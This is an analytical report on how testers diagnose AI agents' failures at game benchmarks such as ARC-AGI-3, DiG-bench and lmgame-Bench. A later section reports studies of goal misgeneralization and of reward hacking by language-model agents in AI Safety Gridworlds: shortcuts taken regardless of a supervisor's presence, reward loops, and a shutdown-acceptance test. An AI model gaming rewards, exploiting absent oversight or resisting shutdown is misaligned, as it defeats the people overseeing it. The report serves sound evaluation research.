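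ARC Prize's May article credits Opus 4.7 with correctly reading ar25's mirrored movement by step 4. A month later, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to get through the same level by brute force and never put the rule into words. The two accounts may refer to different runs, but if they refer to the same one, they contradict each other on whether the model understood the level. Attaching a run and step number to every label would let outsiders check which is the case.

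#### Models as readers

Language models can read far more recordings than people can, sometimes with about the same consistency. In *AlphaDiana*, a model agreed with two people on 88.0% of decisions on average, with a kappa of 0.54, slightly above the people's agreement with each other. But it agreed with one person 91.5% of the time and the other 84.5%, so comparing it with only one of them could have made it look noticeably better or worse.

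Other results show poorer agreement between models and people. On the 104 recordings that everyone labelled in the computer-use audit, kappa was only 0.19 to 0.32 between a person and a model, compared with 0.59 between the two groups of people. These were deliberately hard cases, since the set included all 74 on which the two models had disagreed. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person found planning in 11 of 56 steps, while a model found it in 22.

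A model may also lack the information it needs to judge a run. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the other changed 13. Naagarajan and Streif used a model to judge whether agents had succeeded on τ-bench, and it labeled 99% of the runs failures. The model had access to the conversation but not to the database that success depended on. In a game with an exact win condition, a tester can take the outcome from the environment and use the model only to suggest causes.

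Two models can also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is little evidence that their labels are correct. Before using a model to label thousands of games, a tester should compare its labels on a random sample with labels that people assigned independently.

### What an agent's stated reasoning can show

The contrast between the two models in ARC Prize's study depends heavily on what each wrote. GPT-5.5's official runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it in a separate "analysis mode" meant to make the model describe more explicitly how it interpreted the game and what it would try next. GPT-5.5's official score did not come from this mode, and Opus 4.7's runs used the standard set-up.

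This difference in set-up may account for some of the difference between the models. A model that has to keep explaining its interpretation may produce more interpretations, and ARC Prize found a wide, shifting range of theories in GPT-5.5. The request could also have changed how the model played. Running Opus 4.7 in analysis mode as well would have been a simple check.

Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of why a model acted. In the bandit experiment described earlier, Gemma2 27B usually calculated the right button and then pressed another, so a reader who trusted the calculation would have misjudged the choice. Conversely, a model may act on a rule it never puts into words, so Opus 4.7's silence about the mirror rule would not prove that it hadn't learned the rule.

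Reasoning is more convincing when it predicts what the agent does next. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrote that clicks fill targets, then clicked on targets where this achieved nothing. The theory explains those clicks, and a reader could have suspected it from the moves alone. A passing mention of Breakout is weak evidence, because the model may have made its guess for other reasons and used the name only to describe it. Moves that would make sense in Breakout, but not if the model were exploring with an open mind, would be stronger evidence.

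### When the fault lies in the harness

Replays show what an agent did with the information it had, but a reader can easily overlook information the harness left out. ARC Prize's later reading of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto quotes ARC Prize's conclusion that Sol almost always understood a game's mechanics but failed later, in planning. As the chain of inference gets longer, the model "can't compose what it's learned into a working plan".

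As described earlier, OpenAI traced much of Sol's confusion to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning and its oldest moves.

This undermines ARC Prize's explanation of Sol's failures, but not its description of them. A model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to carry out a long plan, even if it is good at planning. Sol may also have had trouble planning, since it still fell far short of a perfect score after OpenAI changed the settings.

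OpenAI's experiment shows that the harness could produce behaviour similar to that in the May study, a possibility ARC Prize had not ruled out. It doesn't show that the study's diagnoses were wrong, because OpenAI did not report rerunning either of the models studied, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, with the new settings.

The claim that GPT-5.5 could not settle on a theory is the most open to doubt. If its analysis runs also discarded private reasoning, the model had to interpret the game afresh on every turn, and could easily have taken it for Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong. Forgetting fits Opus 4.7's failure less well, since that model held on to a wrong theory. It might still have contributed, because a wrong conclusion can stay in the model's notes after the observations that contradict it are gone.

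The timing of an error helps narrow this down. The official harness holds at most 42 frames. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen both relevant actions by step 6, when the start of the game was probably still in view, so dropped frames don't explain why it failed to connect them then. In ar25, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis can move, but later made up rules about punching holes. By step 227 the harness would have dropped much of the early play, and it could soon have dropped the discovery too.

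Several findings hold whether the model or the harness was at fault. Opus 4.7 won a level of ka59 on a false theory, so an early win doesn't prove understanding. Both models noticed what individual actions did but failed to turn this into a plan, so their failures in those games probably weren't caused by a simple inability to read the screen. To find out how much of the failure came from the models themselves, a tester would have to rerun both with their earlier reasoning available and see which errors came back.

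## Testing a suspected cause by changing one thing

A replay can suggest why an agent lost, but to check, a tester has to change something and run the agent again. The tester first lists the possible causes of the failure and, for each one, predicts what would happen if a single feature of the test changed. The tester then changes only that feature and compares the result with the predictions. Researchers call such an experiment an *ablation*, whether it removes, adds or alters a component.

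The three flawed agents from the corridor game show how this works. The forgetful agent, the misreading agent (which overlooks yellow stars) and the stubborn agent (which only goes EAST) each win six of the nine games, but they respond differently to three changes:

| Change | Forgetful agent | Misreading agent | Stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 wins | 6 wins | 6 wins |
| Print the past moves on the screen | 9 | 6 | 6 |
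| Make every star red | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Tell the agent to turn back after two moves EAST without a star | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Real agents can have several faults at once. An agent that is forgetful and also misreads yellow stars wins four games. Printing its moves or making the stars red adds two wins alone, but doing both adds five. The extra win is the game that starts in cell 4 with a yellow star, which either fault is enough to lose. If every game were like that one, neither change alone would help. A tester who sees no improvement therefore shouldn't rule out a cause before trying the change in combination with others.

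The printed moves and the advice to turn back give the agent something it lacks, while making the stars red removes the need to recognise yellow. A tester can also change the world without making it easier, so that rival explanations predict different moves. For example, if an agent has only ever found the star in one place, moving the star shows whether the agent looks for the star or just goes to that place.

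### Giving the agent the rules

*DiG-bench*, released in August 2026, has 70 games that hide both the rules and the goal from the player. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. The player sees a short string of characters, usually on one line, and responds with a single character. Each game has between 1 and 16 levels, and each level has a limited number of steps.

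Many of the games have a "creative mode", where the player can experiment without using up steps. In one public game, the player has learned to build a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier. In creative mode, the player can discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. The player then has to return to the level, carry the symbol to the barrier and build the bridge there.

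At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Many of the players came from puzzle-solving communities or academic contacts, and some played a single game for more than an hour. The result shows that the games are solvable, but not that a typical person can solve them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) contrasts a model's 20% success rate on the hardest of the seven tiers with individuals who scored 100%, and includes a guess that AI will match people by mid-2027. But *DiG-bench* doesn't report that any one person beat every game. The tiers also sort games by their difficulty for models, so a low model score on the top tier is unsurprising.

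In the basic harness, wins ranged from one for Qwen 3.6 27B to 50 for Claude Opus 5. If we count a game as won when any model won it, as the human result does for people, the models won 57 of the 70 games, including 9 of the 20 in the top two tiers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of 70 games. In the other 52, it might have failed to discover the rules, or discovered them and planned badly. To find out which, the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any strategies or move sequences. Gemini then won 69 games. In the one it still lost, it completed seven of eight levels instead of two.

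With the description, 51 of the 52 losses became wins, so Gemini can evidently plan well enough for almost all of these games once it knows how they work. If poor planning had been the main problem, the description should have made little difference. This result is much stronger evidence than a replay could provide.

However, the description changes more than Gemini's knowledge of the mechanics. It also states the goal, and because it stays in the prompt, Gemini doesn't have to remember what it has worked out. The description removes most of the need to experiment, and Gemini almost stopped using creative mode, which would leave it with a shorter history to read. The researchers had noticed informally that Gemini seemed to play worse as its history grew, so some of the gain could come from the shorter history.

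A tester could check this by letting Gemini take as many steps as it took in its original run, then giving it the description and restarting the level with the old history still in the prompt. If Gemini still wins nearly every game, a long history was not the main problem. Supplying only the goal or only the mechanics, in separate runs, would show which of the two it had failed to discover.

Even then, Gemini could be failing to discover the rules because it chooses uninformative experiments or because it draws the wrong conclusions from good ones. To find out which, the tester could give Gemini the record of a successful player's experiments but not the rules. If Gemini then wins, it can draw the right conclusions from good experiments but had failed to choose them itself.

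#### Agentic harnesses

The researchers also ran some models on the 20 games in the top two tiers using agentic harnesses, which let the models use tools such as code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 did no better with these harnesses than with the basic one. Claude Opus 5 ran in Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

One explanation is that the basic harness already keeps the model's reasoning and, in nearly all runs, the full game history, so an agentic harness that mainly improves memory would add little. The comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit, since most models played each game only once. The two harnesses also differed in more than their tools. Kimi K3, for example, had a context window of 262,000 tokens in the basic harness and one million in the agentic one.

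### The dispute over perception

People often suspect that agents fail at ARC-AGI-3 because of perception, since the player has to make sense of a large grid. *ARC-AGI-3* argues from the Duke harness's success that perception is not the limiting factor, but that harness could have helped the model read the grid.

*DiG-bench* suggests that perception may account for part of the difficulty. It converted the five public ARC-AGI-3 games mentioned earlier to text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then completed all five. The model averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, but the medians were almost the same, at 24 for the model and 23 for people.

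This result fits their explanation, but the rewriting changed much more than the format:

- The researchers had to alter some of the spatial puzzles.
- The basic harness returns Gemini's earlier reasoning to it, which the official ARC harness does not, and OpenAI's experiment showed that such memory settings can matter a great deal.
- Some of Gemini's runs used the PRO-LONG harness instead, and a win in any run counted.
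- Gemini's official score of less than 1% comes from the semi-private games, whereas these five are public.

Gemini's result on the five original games in the same harness is missing, so a reader can't tell how much the text format helped.

#### The same level in different formats

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* comes closer to changing only the format. It tests Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20 under four conditions. With the grid as text, the model ran out of actions after 200 to 300, without finishing the level. With an image it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with an image and a breakdown of the scene, 12. When it could also write search programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

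The effect of the image is large, but the evidence is one trial per format on one easy level. Text grids also take up more context than images, so the model may have read each grid correctly but had trouble using its history.

In a second test, on a harder level of ls20, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots. With an "oracle briefing" that explained the objects and mechanics, it won in 6 actions. The paper concludes that the model could already plan and had failed because of faulty perception. The conclusion about planning is reasonable for this level. But the briefing also revealed the rules, much like the descriptions in *DiG-bench*, so the model could just as well have failed at first because it hadn't discovered them.

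The paper's wider claim has the same weakness. It attributes 72% of its agent's lost points to "perceptual misinduction", but that figure is just the share of points lost on levels the agent didn't finish. The paper defines perceptual misinduction as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. This includes wrongly believing that a switch does nothing, even if the agent sees the switch perfectly.

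The agent's score of 59.4% on the public games, mentioned earlier, came from a run without the paper's perception aids. A run with them scored 63.5%. Other settings may also have differed between the runs, so the aids may not have caused even that four-point gain. If perception were the main obstacle for this agent, the aids would probably have raised its score more.

#### Describing the picture first

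In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested perception on static puzzles. A model first described each image separately, so that the descriptions couldn't reveal the pattern connecting the images. The same model then received the images and descriptions together and solved the puzzle.

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
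| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects activate a board, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% when GPT-4o wrote the image descriptions, while GPT-4o alone scored 93.0%. Most of the difference between the two models on these puzzles therefore seems to come from how well they read the images.

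The result on Mini-ARC is less clear. Wang and colleagues read the model's reasoning on 50 puzzles and labelled each failure by the first step that went wrong. Descriptions reduced the number of perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and the model solved only seven more puzzles. So about half of the perception errors that descriptions removed were replaced by later reasoning errors. Labelling only the first error hides this, because when the model misreads an image, the label doesn't show whether it could have reasoned correctly from an accurate reading.

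The researchers attribute the whole gain from descriptions to better perception. But writing a description also gives the model more text to reason in, so a useful control would be to have it write equally long notes that don't describe the objects. The models are old and the puzzles don't require exploration, so the results are weak evidence of what limits a current agent in ARC-AGI-3.

#### An experiment that could settle it

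A better experiment would use the same new games, model and harness throughout. It would vary two things, a correct list of the visible objects and a description of the rules, and test all four combinations:

| What the agent receives | If the obstacle is reading the grid | If the obstacle is finding the rules | If either is enough to cause a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text grid | Loses | Loses | Loses |
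| Text grid and object list | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Text grid and rules | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Text grid, object list and rules | Wins | Wins | Wins |

If the agent still loses with both aids, the tester should suspect planning or memory. The tester can rerun all four versions in a harness that discards earlier reasoning to see whether the result depends on memory. It might, because GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with images than with text grids in the bare harness, but about equally well with either in the full one.

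The object list should give only colours, shapes and positions, because calling an object "the player" or "the goal" would reveal part of what the agent has to discover. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a program that guessed from a single frame which object the player controlled was right in only 6 of 14 keyboard games. A program should write the list directly from the game's state, since a model might misread the grid or add its own guesses.

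Five games are too few. Even if an aid turned five losses into wins and no wins into losses, a split that one-sided would occur 6% of the time if the aid had no effect. With eight losses turned into wins and no wins into losses, the figure drops below 1%. The model also has to lose some games without the aid, so the test doesn't work on a model that already wins nearly every game.

The tester could also run the experiment in reverse by showing Gemini *DiG-bench* games as coloured grids while still giving it the rules. Gemini won 69 of 70 in text form, so if it won far fewer as grids, difficulty finding the rules couldn't be the reason.

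### Adding one difficulty at a time

A tester can also start with an easy game and add a burden, instead of removing one from a hard game. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) does this with a small grid game. The player sees only the 5-by-5 area around itself and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. The full version adds false readings, hidden cells, spreading hazards, sudden teleports and controls that become less reliable during play.

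With all these difficulties switched on, GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on a 6-by-6 grid and 26% on a 10-by-10 grid. Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. To isolate the effect of each difficulty, the researchers switched them all off and then varied one at a time.

Making the game harder didn't always reduce wins. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with moderate noise than with none, and GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it was teleported to a fixed tile every ten steps. The researchers suggest that teleports can help an agent explore. But the tile might also have been close to a key or the door in those games. A tester could check this by moving the tile.

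These patterns may be noise, because each point on the curves comes from only five games. An agent with a constant 60% chance of winning each game will win all five about 8% of the time and at most one about 9% of the time. With four models and several settings of each difficulty, some peaks and dips will appear by chance. Running many more games, and using the same maps at every setting, would make the curves easier to interpret.

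A difficulty that does little harm alone can still matter in the full game. For example, an agent may cope with a false reading by looking again, but may be unable to look again if a teleport has moved it away. The tester should therefore also start with the full version and switch off one difficulty at a time. If noise in the readings matters only in the full version, it is probably interacting with another difficulty.

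### Changing the evidence during play

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) changed the information an agent receives instead of the difficulty of the world. In its 474 games, the model asks questions about something hidden and then submits an answer. In a simple example, the model has to identify a number from 1 to 4 by asking whether the number is odd and whether it is greater than 2. Each game has five difficulty levels, for 2,370 instances in total.

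The researchers made several changes to the same games, with these success rates:

| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-max | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 49.2% | 43.7% | 45.5% |
| Record of another game left in the conversation | 77.5% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 45.8% |
| Irrelevant text added | 70.3% | 42.8% | 40.3% | 44.2% |
| One false answer, corrected on the next turn | 57.6% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 40.2% |
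| All the evidence supplied at the start | 70.8% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 42.5% |
| Only the evidence the model considers necessary | 48.9% | 37.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% |

Including an old game in the conversation didn't lower the scores, so extra length alone doesn't explain why irrelevant text did. The false answer lowered them more. Fan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to update their beliefs when evidence changes.

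That is plausible, but a correction also interrupts the game and adds a message to the conversation. A control run could interrupt the model at the same point with a message confirming an answer that was already correct. If the model's score fell just as far, changing its beliefs would not explain the drop.

Format errors are another possible cause. A reply in the wrong format ends the game immediately, and the researchers counted 316 such endings for Gemini 3.1 Pro and one timeout. If these came from the 2,370 original games, about half of Gemini's failures in those games were format errors rather than wrong answers. The tester should count format errors separately in every version, because an unexpected correction might cause more of them.

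Supplying all the evidence, which removes the need to choose good questions, helped GPT-5.4 a little and slightly lowered Gemini's score. Choosing questions was therefore probably not the main difficulty in these games, unless the larger amount of evidence created a new difficulty. These small changes are compatible with Gemini's large gain in *DiG-bench*, because *DiG-bench* supplied the rules themselves and Gemini didn't have to infer anything from evidence.

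The last row is harder to interpret. After receiving all the evidence, each model identified the parts it thought unnecessary. The researchers then removed those parts and tested the model again. Gemini discarded 83% of the evidence and did much worse. But a model can be right that it doesn't need either one of two facts and still need one of them. Suppose it knows that a number from 1 to 4 is odd, is greater than 2 and equals 3. It can do without the first fact or the third, but if it loses both, the number could be 3 or 4. Asking explicitly for the smallest sufficient set of facts would show whether the models had judged the evidence badly or had considered each fact separately.

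### Testing what the agent learned

An agent that wins a game may have learned how it works or just found a sequence of moves that succeeds. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate learning from winning. In their benchmark, AutumnBench, an agent explores one of 43 small grid worlds without a score or a goal. It can return to the starting state whenever it likes and decides for itself when to stop exploring. It then takes one of three tests:

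- predict the hidden part of a final frame by choosing from six options
- notice when one of the world's rules changes
- reach a specified arrangement of objects.

An agent that understands the world but plans badly should pass the first two tests and fail the third. If it fails all three, it probably didn't learn the rules, although it may also have misread the grid throughout. The raw scores on the three tests are not directly comparable, because random guessing scores about 17% on the first and close to zero on many planning problems.

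People did better than all five models on every type of test. This is evidence that poor planning isn't the only explanation, since the first test requires no plan. Warrier and colleagues set a demanding human benchmark, the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem. The models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 and tried each problem once.

Resetting and waiting without acting each made up about one in eight of people's distinct actions, but the two together made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter might when changing one detail of a trial.

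The researchers think that people use resets to test hypotheses, but say that only an intervention could show that resets cause better learning. One could remove the reset button and see whether people's scores fall. One could also give the models records of people's exploration before the tests. If the models then do as well as people, their own exploration was the problem; otherwise, at least part of the difficulty lies in what they infer from what they see.

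Some failures already suggest that the problem is inference. In the prediction test, models sometimes noticed that the new frames contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still used the rule to choose an answer. More exploration wouldn't fix this, because the models were ignoring evidence they already had.

### Inability or a different goal

An agent can also score badly because it is pursuing a different goal from the one the tester intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed this in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent must avoid obstacles and collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that had learned to collect the coin would have behaved the same as one that had learned only to reach the end.

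The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately, as failures of capability. An agent that avoids every obstacle but runs past the coin can play the game, so more practice at jumping won't fix the problem.

They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. The more levels they changed this way, the less often the agents ran past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reported that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find the coin anywhere in a new level. This supports the explanation, because changing the suspected cause during training removed the failure.

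Completion scores can hide this problem even after the coin has moved, because an agent may often pick up a coin just because it lies in the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it kept running to the right after passing the coin.

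Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't looking for it, but doesn't show exactly what the agent is doing instead. It may be heading for the wall at the end or just running right. Putting the wall to the left of the starting point would distinguish between these explanations.

#### A score the agent doesn't see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses two scores. The agent receives a visible reward, R, while the tester judges it by a hidden performance score, R*, which covers both the task and the safety of the agent's behaviour. A high R with a low R* suggests that the agent is capable but doing something the tester didn't want. If both are low, the agent may be incapable or may have misunderstood the game.

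In one of these games, an item on the way to the goal adds 5 points to R but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which tests language-model agents on this game, subtracts those 5 points in R*. An agent may take the item because it has no information about the danger, or because it chooses the points despite the danger. Telling the agent what the item does would distinguish between these two causes.

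Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of the original games without explaining the goals. In a game where a supervisor is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. All four models took the dangerous shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the shortcut only when unsupervised.

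A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In a game that tests whether an agent lets itself be shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the shutdown tile, marked "I", for an item. It walked onto the tile and concluded that it had picked the item up. Changing the tile's letter, or telling the model what the tile does, would test whether it still accepts shutdown when it understands what is happening.

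In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. GPT-5-mini settled into such a loop, which Çağatan and Zhao describe as reward hacking. However, the loop earned little even of the visible reward (9.4 out of about 50), so the model may just have played badly.

They also checked whether the models failed because nobody had told them the goal. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without being told, and Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing goal was not the main problem. But stating the goal closed 54% of the gap between the two models, so the missing goal was a large part of the problem for the weaker one. Weaker planning could explain the rest of the gap. Giving Qwen3-235B-Instruct a correct route as well as the goal would test this.

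## Checking whether a diagnosis holds outside the game

An experiment can confirm what makes an agent lose one game without showing that the same weakness matters anywhere else. If the forgetful agent from the corridor has a generally poor memory, it should also lose its place in a long programming job, and printing its past actions should help there too. Testers can check three things:

- whether game scores rise and fall with scores on related tests, but not with scores on unrelated ones
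- whether the diagnosed weakness predicts which other tasks the agent fails
- whether a repair that works in the game also works in those tasks.

Caban explains that in psychological testing, agreement with related tests is *convergent* evidence that a test measures what it should, and a lack of agreement with unrelated tests is *discriminant* evidence. Discriminant evidence is hard to find for AI because strong models tend to do well on unrelated tests too.

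Noise in either test can hide a real relationship. The correlation a tester can expect to see is

r = ρ · √(R₁ · R₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the two abilities and R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the tests. If ρ is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, r is only 0.58. The outside test may also be faulty. Caban mentions a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, and even a very good game would have trouble predicting results like those.

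For the second check, the tester should write down the diagnosis's predictions before running the test, then compare them with predictions based on the overall score alone. Suppose two agents each win 60% of their games, but one mostly loses memory games and the other mostly loses planning games. The first agent should do worse than the second on jobs that depend on an instruction given hours earlier. If both agents fail the same jobs, the diagnosis was no better than the overall score at predicting failures.

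The third check is the most convincing if the repair is narrow. A broad repair, such as replacing the model with a better one, would probably help in both the game and the job, whatever caused the failures.

### lmgame-Bench

*lmgame-Bench*, from May 2025, compared game scores with other benchmarks and tested whether training on one game improves performance elsewhere. It uses six games: Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and *Ace Attorney*. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

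The harness has a perception module and a memory module that testers can switch on separately. In the grid games, the perception module uses the game's own data to give the model a list of the objects on the board and their positions. In the other two games, OpenAI's o3 describes the screen. The memory module supplies recent states and moves, along with advice from o3 on avoiding past mistakes. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play, compared with 60% without it.

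| Model and game | Neither module | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

Giving o4-mini an accurate list of objects quadrupled its Sokoban score, while giving it memory made no difference, so misreading the picture was a large part of its problem. GPT-4o scored zero even with the list, so it must have had another problem.

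The memory module seems to help GPT-4o a lot in 2048, but it only raised the model's score from far below that of random play (100.4) to slightly above it. Some of the gain may come from o3's advice, since o3 was one of the two best players in the benchmark. Having GPT-4o write its own advice would separate the two effects.

#### Correlations with other benchmarks

The researchers then compared eight models' rankings in the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks. The Sokoban rankings were similar to those on mathematics and coding benchmarks, the Tetris and 2048 rankings to those on pattern puzzles, the Candy Crush rankings to those on coding benchmarks, and the Ace Attorney rankings to those on a language benchmark. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its results varied too much.

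With 100 pairs of games and benchmarks, about five would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if none were related. General ability could also produce many of the positive correlations. The contrast between *Ace Attorney* and Sokoban is more useful, because general ability alone would make both games correlate with the same benchmarks.

The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from five categories of benchmark: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated with the actual ranking at 0.93 for Sokoban, between 0.83 and 0.86 for Tetris, Ace Attorney and Candy Crush, and below 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. and 2048.

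The high figures are weaker evidence than they look because they come from only eight models. With so few, five random predictors would explain 5/7 of the variation on average, a correlation of about 0.85. The published weights are never negative, and if the fit required this, fits this good by chance would be less common. The researchers also attribute the 2048 ranking mainly to mathematics and coding, but their fit gives coding no weight in that game and barely predicts the ranking.

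#### Training on one game

A training experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the model's ability instead of just comparing models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on simplified versions of either Sokoban or Tetris, then tested it on other tasks:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6-by-6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
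| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a 2D layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban nearly doubled the Tetris score and almost tripled the WebShop score. It didn't help with mathematics, and the model got worse at database queries. The researchers conclude that skills in spatial reasoning and planning carried over.

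The two Blocksworld rows suggest a narrower explanation. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Training helped a great deal when the model saw the blocks as a symbolic layout but not when it read a description in words, so it may have become better at reading symbolic boards rather than at planning. This can't explain the WebShop result, because WebShop has no such board.

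In later slides, the *lmgame-Bench* team reports that training on school mathematics also improved performance on Tetris, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on practising a game. The team also considered whether the model had only learned the required response format. Asking the model to write out its thinking changed scores considerably even before training, but on 2D Blocksworld the trained model beat the untrained one with or without that request.

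The model rankings are outdated, since every model is from May 2025 or earlier. The finding about perception may also be outdated. *lmgame-Bench* helped models by replacing pictures with text, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in ARC Prize's bare harness when it received pictures instead of text. However, the text in *lmgame-Bench* lists the objects, while the text in ARC-AGI-3 prints 4,096 cells. The training experiment is still well designed, but someone would have to repeat it with a current model.

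### Weak exploration in BuilderBench

In BuilderBench, an agent controls a simulated robot arm to build given structures out of blocks. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, examines four tasks that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in spring 2026. The agent had three attempts at each task and wrote a summary of what it had learned.

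One task is to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so each upper cube's centre of mass is 2 cm from the middle of the lower cube, exactly above its edge, and the slightest push tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach 2.8 cm from its middle and support both centres. The agent did not turn the lower cube and relied on the two upper cubes to steady each other.

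In another task, two cubes have to stay in mid-air, which the arm can do by holding both at once. After its first attempt, the agent decided that there was probably an invisible base under the target, even though cubes placed there during that attempt had rested on the ground.

Ghugare and colleagues hypothesise that weak exploration is the main obstacle, both in what the agent tries and in the ideas it considers. They found that the agent almost always chose the action it expected to solve the task immediately. In its replay study, ARC Prize found something similar in Claude Opus 4.7, which settled on a theory early and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. The two environments have little in common, so this similarity is some evidence that the weakness isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3.

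But the examples don't all have the same cause. With the invisible base, the agent did plan an experiment, and its mistake was to ignore evidence it already had. In a third task, it repeatedly tried to put cubes where there were already other cubes, which Ghugare and colleagues class as a planning failure.

The prompt may also discourage exploration. It tells the agent to aim every action at getting all the cubes into place, and three attempts give it little chance to experiment. A tester could add several practice attempts that don't count and ask the agent to use them for experiments. If the agent then found the 45-degree turn, that would show it can explore but needs to be told when.

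### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the models that scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Later models provide a test of the diagnoses from that spring. These are their scores on the semi-private games in the Standard harness:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Below 1% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
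| By August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% |

The last row has two figures because *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by either figure. With provider adapters, the best scores are at or near 100%.

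In May, ARC Prize concluded that models recognised the effects of individual actions but misunderstood the game as a whole. If that misunderstanding was the main cause of failure, models that succeed should understand the game correctly. GPT-6 Astra's replays fit that prediction. ARC Prize reports that in the game s5i5, the model kept notes on the length of each coloured mechanism, the control that changed it and the order of the remaining moves.

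This is weak support because a better model improves at many things at once. Labelling the newer replays with the May categories would be a better test. If false pictures of the game were the main cause, they should decline faster than other errors as scores rise.

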